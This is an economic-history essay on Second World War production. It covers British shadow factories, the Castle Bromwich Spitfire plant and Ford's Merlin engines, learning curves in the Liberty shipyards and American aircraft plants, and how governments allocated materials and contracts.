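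Under the first engine scheme, each firm made one part of the Bristol Aeroplane Company's Mercury engine. Standard, for example, made the cylinders and Daimler the crankcase. The Air Ministry preferred each firm to make about half an engine, so that it would learn more for wartime, but the firms objected that this would double the cost of jigs and gauges and might cause delay. Bristol supplied drawings, a list of operations for every part and manuals covering the whole production line. It also trained the firms' staff alongside its own workers. The new plants used the same kinds of general-purpose machine tools as Bristol. Sir Herbert Austin, who chaired the group, reasoned that an order for 1,500 engines did not justify special machinery, especially since the Air Ministry might soon want a different version.

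Dividing the engine in this way meant that the slowest firm limited the output of all the others. In February 1937 Humber needed 3,000 drawings of jigs and tools and had received 210. It then had trouble making the blower, which forces air into the engine, and by December its delays threatened the output of the whole group. All the firms reached the target rate in October 1938, nearly two years after receiving authority to produce. The group had built 72 engines by June 1938 and 8,317 by June 1940.

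The government caused part of the delay. At the beginning of 1938 it had not decided what to order after the first batch, and an Air Ministry director unofficially told factory managers to slow to the pace of the slowest firm. The government placed the next order only after Germany annexed Austria in March. The group's costs still fell quickly. Its first 500 engines cost an average of £1,915 each and its third 500 averaged £1,197, while Bristol was paying about £1,490 for each of its own.

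The first airframe factories were less successful. They needed complete drawings before they could make their tooling, and in 1936 only two modern bombers were near completion, the Fairey Battle and the Bristol Blenheim. By the time the car firms began delivering them in 1938, the Battle was obsolete and other aircraft had surpassed the Blenheim. The Air Ministry had also told the firms to tool up for unlimited production, so Austin had far more tooling than it needed for its 1,000 Battles.

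From 1938 the Air Ministry took the opposite risk and planned factories for heavy bombers and an engine whose designs were unfinished. These schemes did much better, although luck helped. Aircraft designs had aged very fast in the mid-1930s, but they aged more slowly early in the war, and improved versions of aircraft from 1938 and 1939 remained useful until 1945.

### Castle Bromwich

The best-known failure of the shadow scheme was a factory planned in 1938 at Castle Bromwich, near Birmingham. Lord Nuffield, the founder of Morris Motors, agreed to manage the plant, which was meant to make 240 Spitfire fighters a month. Builders started work on 14 July 1938, and the government ordered the first 1,000 aircraft in April 1939, according to the local history *Castle Bromwich Aerodrome*. By May 1940 the factory had cost over £4 million, twice its original budget, and had not completed any Spitfires,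 according to Birmingham Civic Society's *Blue Plaque Spitfire Factory*.

On 20 May Lord Beaverbrook, whom Churchill had just made Minister of Aircraft Production, told the armaments firm Vickers-Armstrong to take over the factory. Vickers owned Supermarine, which had designed the Spitfire. Vickers managers found that the tooling was still incomplete and that the system for moving parts through the machine shop had broken down. They ordered 24 more wing jigs, brought in experienced staff from other Vickers factories and replaced the production control system, which workers had been able to abuse.

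Accounts disagree about who was to blame. Birmingham Civic Society holds that Nuffield's managers tried to build Spitfires like cars. McKinstry, a historian of the Spitfire, draws on the memoir of a man who complained of constant stoppages over pay and even suspected political sabotage. The aircraft maker Sir Richard Fairey wrote a damning report on the plant for Beaverbrook, but he had wanted the Spitfire work for his own factory, according to a passage quoted in the online discussion *Fewer problems with UK aircraft production in the 1930s*. In Nuffield's defence, Warwickshire Industrial Archaeology Society's *Wartime Shadow Factory System* blames the number of modifications Supermarine made to early Spitfires. These could well explain incomplete tooling, but they are a much weaker excuse for losing track of parts in the machine shop, an ordinary management failure that a car maker should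 have been able to avoid.

The recovery looks too quick to have been entirely Vickers' work. The factory delivered 10 Spitfires in June, 23 in July, 37 in August and 56 in September. But an aircraft normally took about six months to go from raw material to delivery, so the first ones must have contained many parts made before the takeover, either at Castle Bromwich or elsewhere. Ritchie accepts that the factory may already have overcome many of its early problems by May, though he credits Vickers with a significant increase afterwards. Castle Bromwich eventually built more than half of the roughly 22,000 Spitfires and Seafires, the naval version.

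### Redrawing the Merlin

Ford's British company took on production of the Rolls-Royce Merlin, the engine of the Spitfire and later the Lancaster bomber, at a new government factory in Manchester. Work began in 1939, and during 1940 engineers completely redrew the engine for mass production.

Stanley Hooker, who designed superchargers at Rolls-Royce, later told a story about why this was necessary. According to Ford Authority's *Ford Once Redesigned and Built Rolls Royce Airplane Engines* (2023), Ford's engineers said they could not build to the tolerances in the drawings. In Hooker's telling, they found the tolerances too loose, although he had assumed they meant too tight for a car maker.

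This makes sense if the two firms put engines together differently. If a drawing allows a shaft and its hole each to vary by two thousandths of an inch either way, a skilled fitter can match a large shaft with a large hole, or adjust one of them by hand. A worker on a fast line has to take the next shaft from the bin, and sooner or later will get a large shaft for a small hole. Mass production therefore needs limits tight enough that any shaft fits any hole. Hooker may have exaggerated the contrast, because Rolls-Royce was already making Merlins in quantity to defined limits, but Ford did need drawings that left less to the fitter's judgement.

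Ford took about two years to start production at its Merlin engine factory, though sources differ on the exact date. The Avro Heritage Museum says the factory opened in May 1941. Daily Kos' *The WW2 Shadow Factory system Ford built Merlin engine MOSI* (2012), a blog post about a museum exhibit, counts its output from June, while Ritchie dates the first engines to the end of the year. By 1944 the factory was making more than 400 engines a week. It employed over 17,000 workers at its peak and built 30,428 engines in total, only about 2,000 fewer than Rolls-Royce's main works in Derby.

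Unlike Nuffield, Ford settled its drawings before full production and could leave much of the development of new versions to Derby. It also had more time. Beaverbrook removed Nuffield 22 months after construction began at Castle Bromwich. Ford's factory was probably delivering few engines, if any, about that long after its own construction began.

### Fixed tooling and changing designs

How much special tooling a firm should buy depends mainly on how many identical copies it expects to make. In June 1940, American officials asked Ford's American parent company to make Merlins as well. *Packard Builds the Rolls-Royce Merlin* (McCutcheon, 2026) reconstructs the negotiations from army records. Ford guessed that 3,000 engines would cost $43.5 million, plus $23 million for tooling. The tooling would have added about $7,700 to an engine that otherwise cost $14,500. If Ford had also made 6,000 engines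 for Britain, as the officials hoped, the tooling would have added only about $2,600 to each engine.

Colonel Oliver Echols, who handled the purchase for the Army Air Corps, complained that the army had no clear idea what it was buying and that Ford hardly knew what it would be making. Under one proposal, Ford would tool up completely while it built and tested the first 12 engines. If they proved unsatisfactory, the government would cancel the contract and still pay the $23 million. The plan collapsed within days because Ford refused to build engines for Britain, and the remaining order was too small to justify production. Packard took the work instead.

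Rolls-Royce divided the work among its factories to reconcile mass production with the need to introduce new engine versions. Derby developed new versions and made the first of them. Ernest Hives, who ran the works, called it "a huge development factory rather than a manufacturing plant". A new government-financed factory at Crewe had more special machinery but could still switch to new versions. At Glasgow, Rolls-Royce set up each machine for a single operation so unskilled workers could run it. Crewe cost about £6,600 for each engine of planned monthly output, and Glasgow cost £12,500. This comparison exaggerates the cost of mass production because Glasgow also needed its own foundry and toolrooms. Glasgow also needed far less skilled labour.

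Established airframe firms used some tooling that they could change cheaply. By 1941 several British firms were shaping light alloy in hydraulic presses with a rubber pad. The pad pushed the sheet over a single form and replaced the second die of an ordinary press, so a design change required only one new form. A properly equipped group of these presses could make over 20,000 parts a week.

Flexible methods let British firms improve aircraft quickly. Rolls-Royce and Supermarine proposed the Spitfire 5, with a more powerful Merlin, in December 1940, and deliveries began in March 1941. When A. V. Roe's Manchester bomber turned out badly, the firm redesigned it with four Merlins as the Lancaster and reused many of the jigs and tools, which saved the government £1.7 million. The firm received a production order in November 1940 and delivered the first Lancaster 11 months later. It could deliver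 that quickly partly because most of the new design was complete by July 1940.

These improvements reduced output because every change interrupted production, and planners consistently underestimated the loss. Britain also prepared to build three types of heavy bomber at once because it could not tell which would succeed. It committed three factories to the Short Stirling before the aircraft's weaknesses became clear, and had great difficulty switching them to other work. German planners concentrated on a single type, the Heinkel 177, which failed and left the country without an effective heavy bomber. Germany also had a problem like Britain's with the Battle when the car maker Opel finished tooling for an ageing aircraft shortly before the authorities told it to prepare for a newer one.

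American industry went further towards mass production than British industry did. The United States could wait longer for the results because it was much further from the fighting and could order in far larger numbers. In 1940, Britain needed a factory that could make a better Spitfire in three months more than one expected to reach enormous output in three years.

### What an early start bought

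Beaverbrook raised aircraft output within weeks in the summer of 1940 without building factories. He had firms work longer hours and run down their stocks of materials and parts. They cut spares to less than 6 per cent of output, though the Air Ministry had wanted 15 to 20 per cent. Officials also moved machine tools to the most urgent work, including 468 from new factories meant to make Bristol's Hercules engine. These measures shortened the usual six months between raw material and finished aircraft, but firms could not repeat them until they had rebuilt their stocks.

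Aircraft deliveries fell from 4,607 in the third quarter of 1940 to 4,110 in the fourth. Bombing and the move of production to scattered sites caused part of the drop, and the emergency measures had also used up what the firms had in reserve. Much of the recovery in 1941 came from factories that the Air Ministry had approved in the year before the war. Beaverbrook could not have ordered these factories in May 1940 and had them producing that summer, however much he spent.

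Machine tools were especially hard to get quickly, because every country was trying to buy them at once. In 1940 builders finished most British aircraft factories before the machines arrived. By June 1941 the Ministry of Aircraft Production was still waiting for 13,000 machine tools it had ordered, and another 12,000 stood idle in factories for lack of other equipment. The shortage cut output at Rolls-Royce's Glasgow works by about 15 engines a week.

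The British government's commitments to aircraft factories and equipment rose from under £10 million in 1936 to more than £425 million by 1945, according to Hornby's *Factories and Plant* (1958), a volume of the British official history. Some of the later spending did very little to speed up production. After the bombing of 1940, the ministry decided to move part of Bristol's production into underground quarries, a project that eventually cost nearly £12 million. Construction took so long that the ministry abandoned the original plan and installed a new engine unit instead, which delivered its first engine in September 1943.

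In 1941 the government considered building four new heavy bomber factories but decided against it. Officials doubted that they could build and staff the plants and get the required output within two years, so they relied on extensions, second shifts and subcontractors. Hornby thinks this was probably right. He judges that by the time the factories were ready, the government would no longer have needed them or would have been unable to staff them.

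## Shipyards, aircraft lines and learning from experience

The Liberty ship programme avoided most of the design changes that held up Willow Run. The Maritime Commission had adapted the design from a British cargo ship. A Liberty was about 440 feet long and made only 11 knots. It had an old-fashioned reciprocating steam engine because the navy needed the country's turbines and gears for warships. Sixteen American yards delivered 2,699 Liberty ships in four years. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson 1999) calls this by far the largest production run of a single class of ship.

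### How the new yards worked

A traditional yard assembled most of a hull on the slipway, the sloping berth for launching the ship. Workers laid the keel, raised the frames and riveted on the plates one at a time. A slipway was a long, heavy structure beside deep water, so a yard had only a few, and each hull occupied one until it could float.

The Liberty yards shortened each ship's time on the slipway by doing much of the work elsewhere. On flat ground behind the slipways, workers welded plates and frames into large sections, which cranes then lifted into place. Yards also built the deckhouse separately. It weighed 200 tons, and four cranes together lifted it aboard, according to the website Naval Gazing (2021).

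Welding suited this system better than riveting. Riveters need overlapping plates with matching holes, and someone on the far side to hold each rivet while they hammer it. Welders can join plates edge to edge, which saves steel. When a section lies flat, they can also turn it so that they always weld downwards, the easiest position for a beginner.

The new yards often had a dozen or so slipways. A yard with twelve slipways that keeps each hull on the slipway for 60 days launches six ships a month. If it halves that time, it launches twelve. The Commission could therefore raise output by building more yards and by getting hulls off the slipways sooner.

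The first Liberty ships took more than six months from keel-laying to delivery, but by late 1943 the yards needed about 30 days, according to Thompson. The labour needed per ship fell less sharply, by 55 per cent between December 1941 and December 1944, from somewhat over a million hours to roughly half a million. Output per hour therefore rose by 122 per cent. That is a compound rate of about 30 per cent a year, more than ten times the long-run average for the American economy. Writers often give the rate as 40 per cent a year because they divide 122 by three without compounding.

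Building time fell further than labour per ship because the yards put more people on each ship at once and did more of the work before laying the keel, the point from which building time was measured. In the extreme case, one of Henry Kaiser's yards at Richmond, California, launched the *Robert E. Peary* in November 1942, four days and fifteen and a half hours after laying her keel, and delivered her about three days later. Kaiser's managers wanted to beat another of his yards, which had recently launched a ship in ten days. Workers had assembled much of the *Peary* beforehand, and the yard gave her labour and cranes that it would normally have spread over several ships. She demonstrated the value of prefabrication, but a year later the typical Liberty ship still took about four times as long to build.

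### Why British yards kept their methods

British yards were under at least as much pressure, but their output of merchant ships hardly grew. Most stood on crowded rivers such as the Clyde, the Tyne and the Wear, with streets and railways close behind. They had little flat ground for assembling large sections and few cranes that could lift one. To prefabricate on the American scale, owners would have had to rebuild their yards, and in 1941 Britain could not spare the ships that would have gone unbuilt during the work.

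Owners also remembered the years between the wars, when orders collapsed and the industry bought up and closed some of its own yards. They expected another slump after the war, so they had little reason to spend heavily on new plant. Skilled workers had been through the interwar slump too. Their unions had strict rules about which trade did which job, and many riveters did not want welders or beginners to take over their work. The yards also had to build warships and repair damaged ships, so they could not organize around one design.

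The British government could buy ships from the United States instead. In late 1940 it sent a shipbuilding mission there, which ordered 60 simple freighters from yards that did not yet exist. The Liberty design came from these ships. America had spare land and steel, many people looking for work, and no enemy bombers overhead. From 1942 the British government helped its own yards buy cranes and welding equipment, but it mostly improved old sites gradually.

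By some accounts, experienced British yards used fewer labor hours to build a comparable ship than American yards did. But American methods allowed yards to employ huge numbers of people who had never built a ship. Britain was short of workers of every kind by 1942, so it could not have taken full advantage of those methods even with new yards.

### The learning curve

Before the war, engineers had already noticed that the labour needed for an aircraft fell in a regular way as a factory built more of them. Theodore Wright, who later directed American aircraft production, published the pattern in 1936. The usual formula for this learning curve is

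c(Q) = c(1) × Q^(−b)

where c(Q) is the cost of the Qth unit, c(1) is the cost of the first, and b measures how steeply cost falls. Every doubling of the total number built multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). On an "80 per cent curve" that multiplier is 0.8, so b is −ln 0.8 / ln 2, or about 0.32. Five doublings then bring the cost down to about 33 per cent of its starting level:

| Units built so far | Doublings | Cost of the latest unit |
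|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 1 | 80 |
| 4 | 2 | 64 |
| 8 | 3 | 51.2 |
| 16 | 4 | 41.0 |
| 32 | 5 | 32.8 |

The first doubling of total output takes one extra unit, and the fifth takes sixteen. At a constant rate of production, each further 20 per cent cut in cost therefore takes twice as long as the one before. Cost falls at a steady rate only if total output keeps doubling at regular intervals.

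The learning curve formula does not include time, so a yard that builds 32 ships in four months ends up with the same cost as one that takes four years. Under this formula, pressure lowers costs sooner only because it makes a yard build ships sooner. If pressure also sped up learning, a yard under pressure would have lower costs than one that had built the same number of ships more slowly. This is hard to test because wartime factories were changing almost everything else at the same time.

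### Equipment in the Liberty yards

Using records in the National Archives, an early version of Thompson's study (1997) found that output per worker at Calship, a very large Los Angeles shipyard, had risen together with the amount of equipment per worker, while the quality of its Liberty ships had fallen. Thompson concluded that several of the usual assumptions about these ships were wrong. Economists had long used them as one of the purest examples of learning from experience, because the design hardly changed and they assumed that the yards had roughly the same equipment throughout.

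Shipyards added equipment as they gained experience, which makes the two effects hard to separate. If a yard installs new cranes between its twentieth ship and its fortieth, a researcher who knows only the ship count will credit experience with gains that came from the cranes. In the published article, Thompson (2001) reported that estimates of the learning rate were sensitive to the new figures on capital. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, read him as showing that higher capital accounted for most of the gain, a stronger claim than the one in his own summary.

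Even so, a good deal of learning remained. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2024) quotes values of b of 0.26 and 0.21 from Thompson's article. At those values, each doubling cuts labour by about 16 or 14 per cent, compared with 20 per cent on an 80 per cent curve.

Management probably explains some of the rest. According to Lafond and colleagues, Searle's 1945 study of the yards found that improvement rates varied more between yards than between ship types within a yard. If learning came automatically with each ship, yards building the same design should have improved at similar rates.

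The yards also seem to have kept what they learned. Earlier researchers had estimated that shipyards forgot quickly, so past experience soon stopped lowering costs. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, found much lower rates of forgetting, possibly zero. Since wartime workers came and went constantly, much of the knowledge was presumably in the yards' drawings, fixtures and routines.

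### Cracked hulls

In January 1943 a new welded tanker, the *Schenectady*, broke almost in two in calm water at her dock in Portland, Oregon. Liberty ships had the same weakness. The steel of the time became brittle in the cold, and stress concentrated at the square corners of the cargo hatches, where a small flaw in a weld could start a crack. The crack could then run from one welded plate to the next, sometimes right round the ship, whereas in a riveted hull it would usually have stopped at the edge of the plate.

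About a thousand of the nearly 4,700 welded merchant ships built for the Maritime Commission are usually said to have developed fractures. Most of the fractures were minor, but eight ships were lost. The remedies were fairly simple. Yards rounded the hatch corners and riveted straps along the hull to stop cracks from spreading.

A ship that later cracked counted as one launch and one delivery, just like a sound ship. Thompson therefore used the probability of serious fractures to measure quality, and concluded that part of the yards' measured productivity gain came from building worse ships. Haste cannot explain all the fractures, since even careful yards had to use the same flawed steel and hatch design. But most of the ships shared those flaws, so a fracture rate that rose with output per worker suggests that workmanship suffered.

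The hours recorded for each ship could also be too low. According to Naval Gazing, yards sometimes delivered a ship and sent it straight to a repair yard to have doors and other fittings replaced, because doing the work themselves would have delayed the next hull. Unless the ship's total included the repair yard's hours, the builder looked more efficient than it was.

Part of the problem came from the Commission's earlier decision to save time by adopting welding on a vast scale before engineers understood how welded hulls behaved in cold seas. The British army had similarly ordered the Churchill tank before anyone had tested it. Adopting welding early was still probably the right decision. Submarines were sinking far more ships than fractures ever would, and new construction did not begin to exceed Allied losses every month until December 1942. If the Commission had spent a year testing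 welded hulls, the Allies would almost certainly have lost more ships and lives than they did to the cracks.

### Experience and the passage of time

Costs can also fall for reasons unrelated to a plant's own experience, as better tools, materials and methods spread from other firms. In peacetime it is very hard to distinguish this general progress from learning. If a firm's output grows at a steady rate g, its cumulative output soon grows at nearly the same rate, so the logarithm of cumulative output rises by about g each year. Experience measured this way rises steadily with time, so a statistical model cannot separate their effects on cost. Causation can also run from cost to output, because a product that becomes cheaper attracts more buyers.

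Wartime production largely avoids both difficulties. The armed forces ordered weapons mainly according to what they needed in battle. Monthly output of many weapons rose steeply, levelled off and then fell, while the total built kept rising. Ford, for example, began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943 and reached a peak of 400 a month that September. By the following spring monthly output had dropped sharply, but the hours needed to build each car kept falling roughly along a learning curve. High monthly output therefore cannot have been the main reason for the improvement.

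Lafond and colleagues combined 152 monthly series on labour productivity in ships, aircraft and vehicles with cost data for more than 500 military products. They attributed about half of the average fall in costs to experience and half to time. If a product's cost fell to 64 per cent of its starting level, for example, an equal split would mean that experience alone reduced it to 80 per cent and time reduced that amount by a further 20 per cent. The effect of experience varied widely between products, however, and was very small for some.

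On this evidence, war demand did lower costs, but the half credited to experience includes more than learning in the ordinary sense. It also includes anything else that grew in step with total output, such as research or, as in Thompson's shipyards, equipment. The half credited to time may include effects of the war. If a better riveting method spread through the aircraft industry because the government pressed firms to share it, the model would count the savings as an effect of time, although the war caused them.

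### Aircraft plants under pressure

Ilzetzki asked more directly whether high demand made plants more productive. American aircraft makers had to report every month how many hours of work had gone into the last aircraft they delivered of each model, including parts assembled elsewhere. The data cover 61 plants and 83 models, in 204 combinations of plant and model (Ilzetzki 2023, working paper). From these reports and records of floor space and shifts, he calculated each production line's total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital. He adjusted TFP for the plant's weekly operating hours, because running machines for longer, for example by adding a night shift, does not in itself make a plant more productive.

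A simple comparison of output and productivity would be misleading, because each affects the other. When Douglas Aircraft shifted production of its C-54 transport to a new plant in Chicago, the plant built few aircraft at first, partly because its productivity was low. A researcher might conclude instead that the low output caused the low productivity. Officials also tended to give orders to the plants they expected to deliver fastest.

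Ilzetzki needed changes in demand that were unrelated to a particular plant's performance, and he found them in military strategy. After heavy losses among unescorted bombers in 1943, for instance, the Army Air Forces made escorting bombers the main task of their fighters in Britain. Such a decision raises demand at every fighter plant, regardless of how well it is performing. He therefore predicted demand on each production line from the national output of the same broad type of aircraft (bomber, fighter, transport or trainer), excluding that line's own output. He then tracked the line's productivity over the following months, allowing for permanent differences between lines and for changes that affected the whole industry.

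The method would fail if, say, the government had bought more fighters because fighter plants as a group had become more efficient. Ilzetzki tested for this by controlling for productivity growth on other lines making the same type of aircraft, and still found that demand raised productivity.

The table shows the percentage rise in TFP in the twelve months after a 1 per cent increase in demand. Constrained plants are those that used their capital for more hours a week than the median at the start of the war, and slack plants are those that used it for fewer.

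| Plants | Basic estimate | With the line's past output held constant |
|---|---|---|
| All plants | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Slack plants | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Constrained plants | 0.50 | 0.44 |

The figure for all plants comes from a separate calculation, so it is not an average of the other two. A simple correlation, which does not correct for reverse causation, gives only 0.015.

Ilzetzki calls the larger gain in constrained plants "learning by necessity". A plant that runs one shift can meet a large order by adding another. A plant that already runs two long shifts six days a week would have to pay for more overtime and wear out its machines, so it has more to gain from changing its methods. Suppose a new layout costs $1 million and would save a slack plant $600,000 and a busy one $1.5 million. Only the busy plant would adopt it.

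At Boeing's B-17 bomber plant in Seattle, one of the busiest, output per worker rose by 240 per cent between Pearl Harbor and the end of the war, while capital per worker rose by 60 per cent. If capital has the usual weight of one third in production, the extra equipment explains a gain of only about 17 per cent, so TFP nearly tripled. Skilled workers cannot have been the cause, because many of Boeing's experienced craftsmen had enlisted or become supervisors, and their replacements often stayed only a year or two.

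Boeing mainly changed how it organized the work. Ilzetzki draws on a study by Mishina, who found that managers abolished the central store of finished parts and kept only eight to ten days' supply in small bins near the work. They also divided the aircraft into more sections, so that more people could work on it without getting in one another's way. At Santa Monica, Douglas introduced three-dimensional cutaway drawings that inexperienced workers could read. Across the industry, the typical plant went from sending out 10 per cent of its assembly hours to 30 per cent, mostly to small feeder plants.

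The size of these effects is uncertain. Taken literally, an effect of 0.50 means that TFP would have quadrupled as American aircraft output grew sixteenfold, but Ilzetzki puts the actual increase in the average plant at 35 per cent over the war. His estimate may be right for how much more productive one line becomes than another when it gets more orders, but it does not describe the expansion as a whole, during which every plant was also taking on beginners. The estimate has also grown between versions, from 0.2 in slides that Ilzetzki (2021) presented to about 0.33 in the working paper and 0.50 in the published version.

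The contrast between constrained and slack plants is less certain than the overall effect. Between January 1943 and January 1945, output per worker rose by 127 per cent in slack plants and 104 per cent in constrained ones. The slack plants were on average half as old, so they probably had more easy improvements to make, and Ilzetzki's method is meant to allow for such differences. But when he classified plants by how busy they had been a year earlier, rather than at the start of the war, the estimate became too imprecise to show a contrast.

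Ilzetzki also did not find the kind of quality loss that Thompson found in ships, though the evidence is thin. No general quality record for wartime aircraft seems to survive. Ilzetzki did find that the few modification centres that served a single plant did not take on more people as the plant's productivity rose. Such hiring would have suggested that the centres were repairing careless work.

### More experience, or faster learning?

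Wartime pressure made factories gain experience sooner. Without the war, no American yard would have built a hundred copies of one freighter in two or three years. On any plausible learning curve, the hundredth cost much less to build than the first.

Ilzetzki found that plants with the same amount of experience became more productive when they faced more demand, which a plain learning curve cannot explain. When he held past output constant, in the right-hand column of his results, the effect of demand fell only from 0.50 to 0.44. If high demand had raised productivity only by adding to experience, the effect should have disappeared.

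Some of that extra gain may come from the rate of production rather than from learning. A plant that builds 200 aircraft a month can keep a specialist busy on a small job that would not fill a worker's time at a plant that builds 20. Such gains could stop or even reverse when orders fall. Mishina found that productivity at Boeing stopped growing once production slowed, while Ford's armoured car kept getting cheaper. Lafond and colleagues say that the Boeing pattern does not hold across their data.

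Much of the rest came from adopting methods that car firms already used. Aircraft firms had not used line production in peacetime because it cost too much at such low volumes, according to a 1955 study by Lilley and colleagues that Ilzetzki quotes. There is much less evidence that pressure helped anyone discover new methods faster. Field argues that what firms learned from mass-producing weapons had little relevance after the war.

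An order can also be large without being urgent. A government that ordered 10,000 bombers over fifteen years would give a firm good reason to build a production line, but the firm would not need overtime or crowded floors. The only evidence here that urgency itself made plants learn faster is the contrast between constrained and slack plants, which is the least certain part of Ilzetzki's results. The number of identical ships and aircraft that governments were willing to buy can explain most of the wartime learning.

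## How governments directed materials, money and contracts

A firm needed more than a large order for aircraft engines to justify building an engine factory, because it might have little use for the factory once the orders stopped. In 1940 no manager could tell whether the orders would last five months or five years. EBSCO's *United States Begins Mobilization for World War II* reports that many American industrialists expected Depression conditions to return after the war. Governments reduced this risk by guaranteeing to buy the output, paying for the plant or helping the firm recover its cost, and taking on most of the loss if the war ended early. Later they also forbade firms to make many of their ordinary products.

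### Who paid and who carried the risk

The Revenue Act of 1940 gave a tax benefit to American firms that built defence plants with their own money. They could deduct 20 per cent of a new plant's cost from their taxable profits each year for five years. Suppose a plant cost $10 million and would normally last 20 years. The firm might ordinarily deduct $500,000 a year, but the Act let it deduct $2 million. At a tax rate of 40 per cent, that cut its yearly tax bill by $800,000 instead of $200,000. The deductions add up to $10 million either way, but the firm gained by taking them during the war, when its profits were large, rather than in a post-war slump.

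A firm that used this concession still owned a plant it might not need. For firms that would not take that risk, the government set up the Defense Plant Corporation in August 1940, as a subsidiary of the federal lending agency that Jesse Jones had built up during the Depression. According to PBS's *Brother, Can You Spare A Billion?*, the armed services and production agencies told the corporation what plants they needed, and it paid for them. A private firm then leased and ran each plant, often with an option to buy it after the war, and could hand it back if the orders stopped.

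American Affairs' *When the Government Owned Factories* quotes the corporation's executive vice president, John Snyder, who later recalled advancing more than $11 billion in three or four years. By the end of the war the corporation owned 10 to 12 per cent of the country's industrial capacity, according to SNAC's *Defense Plant Corporation*. Alcoa's expansion shows how much the terms mattered. Critics had accused the aluminium producer of expanding too slowly up to 1941, but it began building once it could get these contracts, and its output tripled between 1941 and 1943.

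British firms in the shadow factories carried even less risk than American leaseholders, because the state paid for the labour and materials as well as the plant. This made them closer to hired managers than to leaseholders running their own businesses in public buildings.

When a firm had never made a weapon before, neither side knew what price to put in the contract, so American officials usually offered to repay the firm's costs and add a fixed fee. Gropman (1996), in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, puts the legal limit on the fee at 7 per cent, the usual fee at 5 per cent and the Army Air Forces' usual fee at 4 per cent. If both sides expected a cost of $100 million and agreed on a fee of $5 million, but the cost reached $130 million, the government would pay $135 million and the firm would still earn $5 million. Gropman objects that profits rose with costs, but an overrun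 raised a firm's profit only if officials used the higher cost to set the fee on its next contract. Still, the firm lost nothing from an overrun, so it had little reason to economize. The arrangement did allow the firm to start work before anyone knew what the product would cost.

Donald Nelson, a former executive of the retailer Sears, headed the War Production Board from its creation in January 1942. From March, the board had officials negotiate contracts instead of inviting competing bids, which saved much time.

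Bans on civilian goods made war work more attractive by removing the alternative. In October 1941 the government stopped non-essential construction and told manufacturers to stop using copper in almost all civilian products. In February and May 1942, around the time it stopped car production, it ended production of more than 400 civilian goods that used iron and steel. International Silver, a tableware maker, switched to making surgical instruments, cartridge brass and automatic rifles. The board could compel any producer to accept a war order but seldom had to. Many small firms could neither convert nor get materials for their old products, and some went bankrupt. About 100 very large companies received most of the contracts.

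### How priorities lost their value

Government funding for a factory did not guarantee it raw materials. The historian Alan Milward, quoted by Gropman, found that the government helped build completely new factories that had no chance of getting the materials they needed.

The United States first allocated scarce materials through priority ratings. An official rated each contract on a scale that began at A-1, and manufacturers had to fill higher-rated orders first. The main contractor could also rate its own orders from suppliers.

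Suppose a steel mill can roll 100 tons a month and has four orders for 50 tons each. Destroyers are rated A-1, tanks A-2, trucks A-3 and cranes A-4. The destroyers and tanks get all their steel, and the trucks and cranes wait. The truck official doesn't want the blame for a delay, so he raises his order to A-1, and the tank and crane officials do the same. The mill now has 200 tons of A-1 orders and only 100 tons of steel. An A-1 order has an even chance of being filled, the same as if nobody had issued any ratings. If the mill divides the steel equally, each programme gets half of what it needs and may not be able to finish anything. A new AA rating would help only until officials upgraded their orders again.

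*The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) describes how American officials did much the same. In November 1941 they split the A-1 rating into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and they later added higher ratings, up to AAA. Contractors made the problem worse by putting top ratings on their orders for parts.

A rating also set no limit on how much a firm could order or how early. *Full Tide of War*, part of the Bureau of the Budget's official history, reports that some shipyards held steel they could not use for 18 months while the builders of anti-submarine escorts urgently needed it. Officials also had poor figures. The Army and Navy Munitions Board estimated that an army of 4 million would need 25,000 tons of copper over two years, but the real requirement was nearly 1 million tons.

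Industry could not have filled all the orders, however well they were ranked. In January 1942 the services' programmes for that year totalled about $60 billion, while the official estimate of what industry could produce was about $40 billion. Industry beat the estimate by about 10 per cent, still far short of the programmes. That summer and autumn, scores of production lines, and perhaps hundreds, stopped briefly because they had run out of materials. The army's supply programme for 1942 fell from $62 billion in February to $31 billion in November, roughly what industry delivered for it.

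### The Controlled Materials Plan

The War Production Board first tried to replace priorities by deciding how much material each manufacturer could buy, using detailed reports on its contracts and stocks. The board did not have enough staff to do this for a whole economy. In November 1942 it announced the simpler Controlled Materials Plan, which rationed only steel, copper and aluminium. Its chief author was Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had joined the board from the Munitions Board. He drew partly on British steel allocation, which an American committee had just studied in England. He expected that limiting a programme's metal would also force it to reduce its demands for labour and everything else.

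The plan worked in quarterly rounds. Each contractor listed the metal that it and its suppliers needed to make one unit of a product, and sent the list to the government agency that had placed the order. These claimant agencies numbered seven at first, including the army, the navy and the Maritime Commission, and fourteen by August 1943, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Interrelated Methods Distribution Materials and Fabricated Parts* (1943). Each agency submitted its total needs to the board. A committee compared the requests with the expected supply and gave each agency an allotment. The agency then had to fit its programmes to its allotment and divide the metal among its contractors, who passed shares on to their suppliers. Each share carried a number that worked like a ration coupon at the mill. Cheating could bring a fine of $10,000 and a year in prison.

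In the earlier example, the committee might issue coupons for 50 tons to destroyers, 30 to tanks, 20 to trucks and none to cranes. Every coupon holder would then get steel, because the coupons add up to the 100 tons the mill can roll. The tank programme's managers would know in advance that they had to scale it back.

The table shows how this worked in the last quarter of 1943, using figures that Landon-Lane and Rockoff take from the board's reports.

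| Metal | Agencies' requests | Estimated supply | Allotted to agencies | Passed on to main contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel (million short tons) | 19.6 | 15.4 | 16.7 | 15.9 |
| Alloy steel (million short tons) | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Copper (million pounds) | 450 | 345 | 364 | 331 |
| Aluminium (million pounds) | 803 | 782 | 728 | 686 |

The agencies asked for 27 per cent more carbon steel than the mills were likely to make. The board allotted somewhat more than the expected supply, apparently to keep pressure on the mills. But the agencies did not use all their allotments, and in copper and aluminium they passed on less than the total supply. Landon-Lane and Rockoff infer that the metals were no longer very scarce, since few contractors desperate for metal would have let a coupon go unused.

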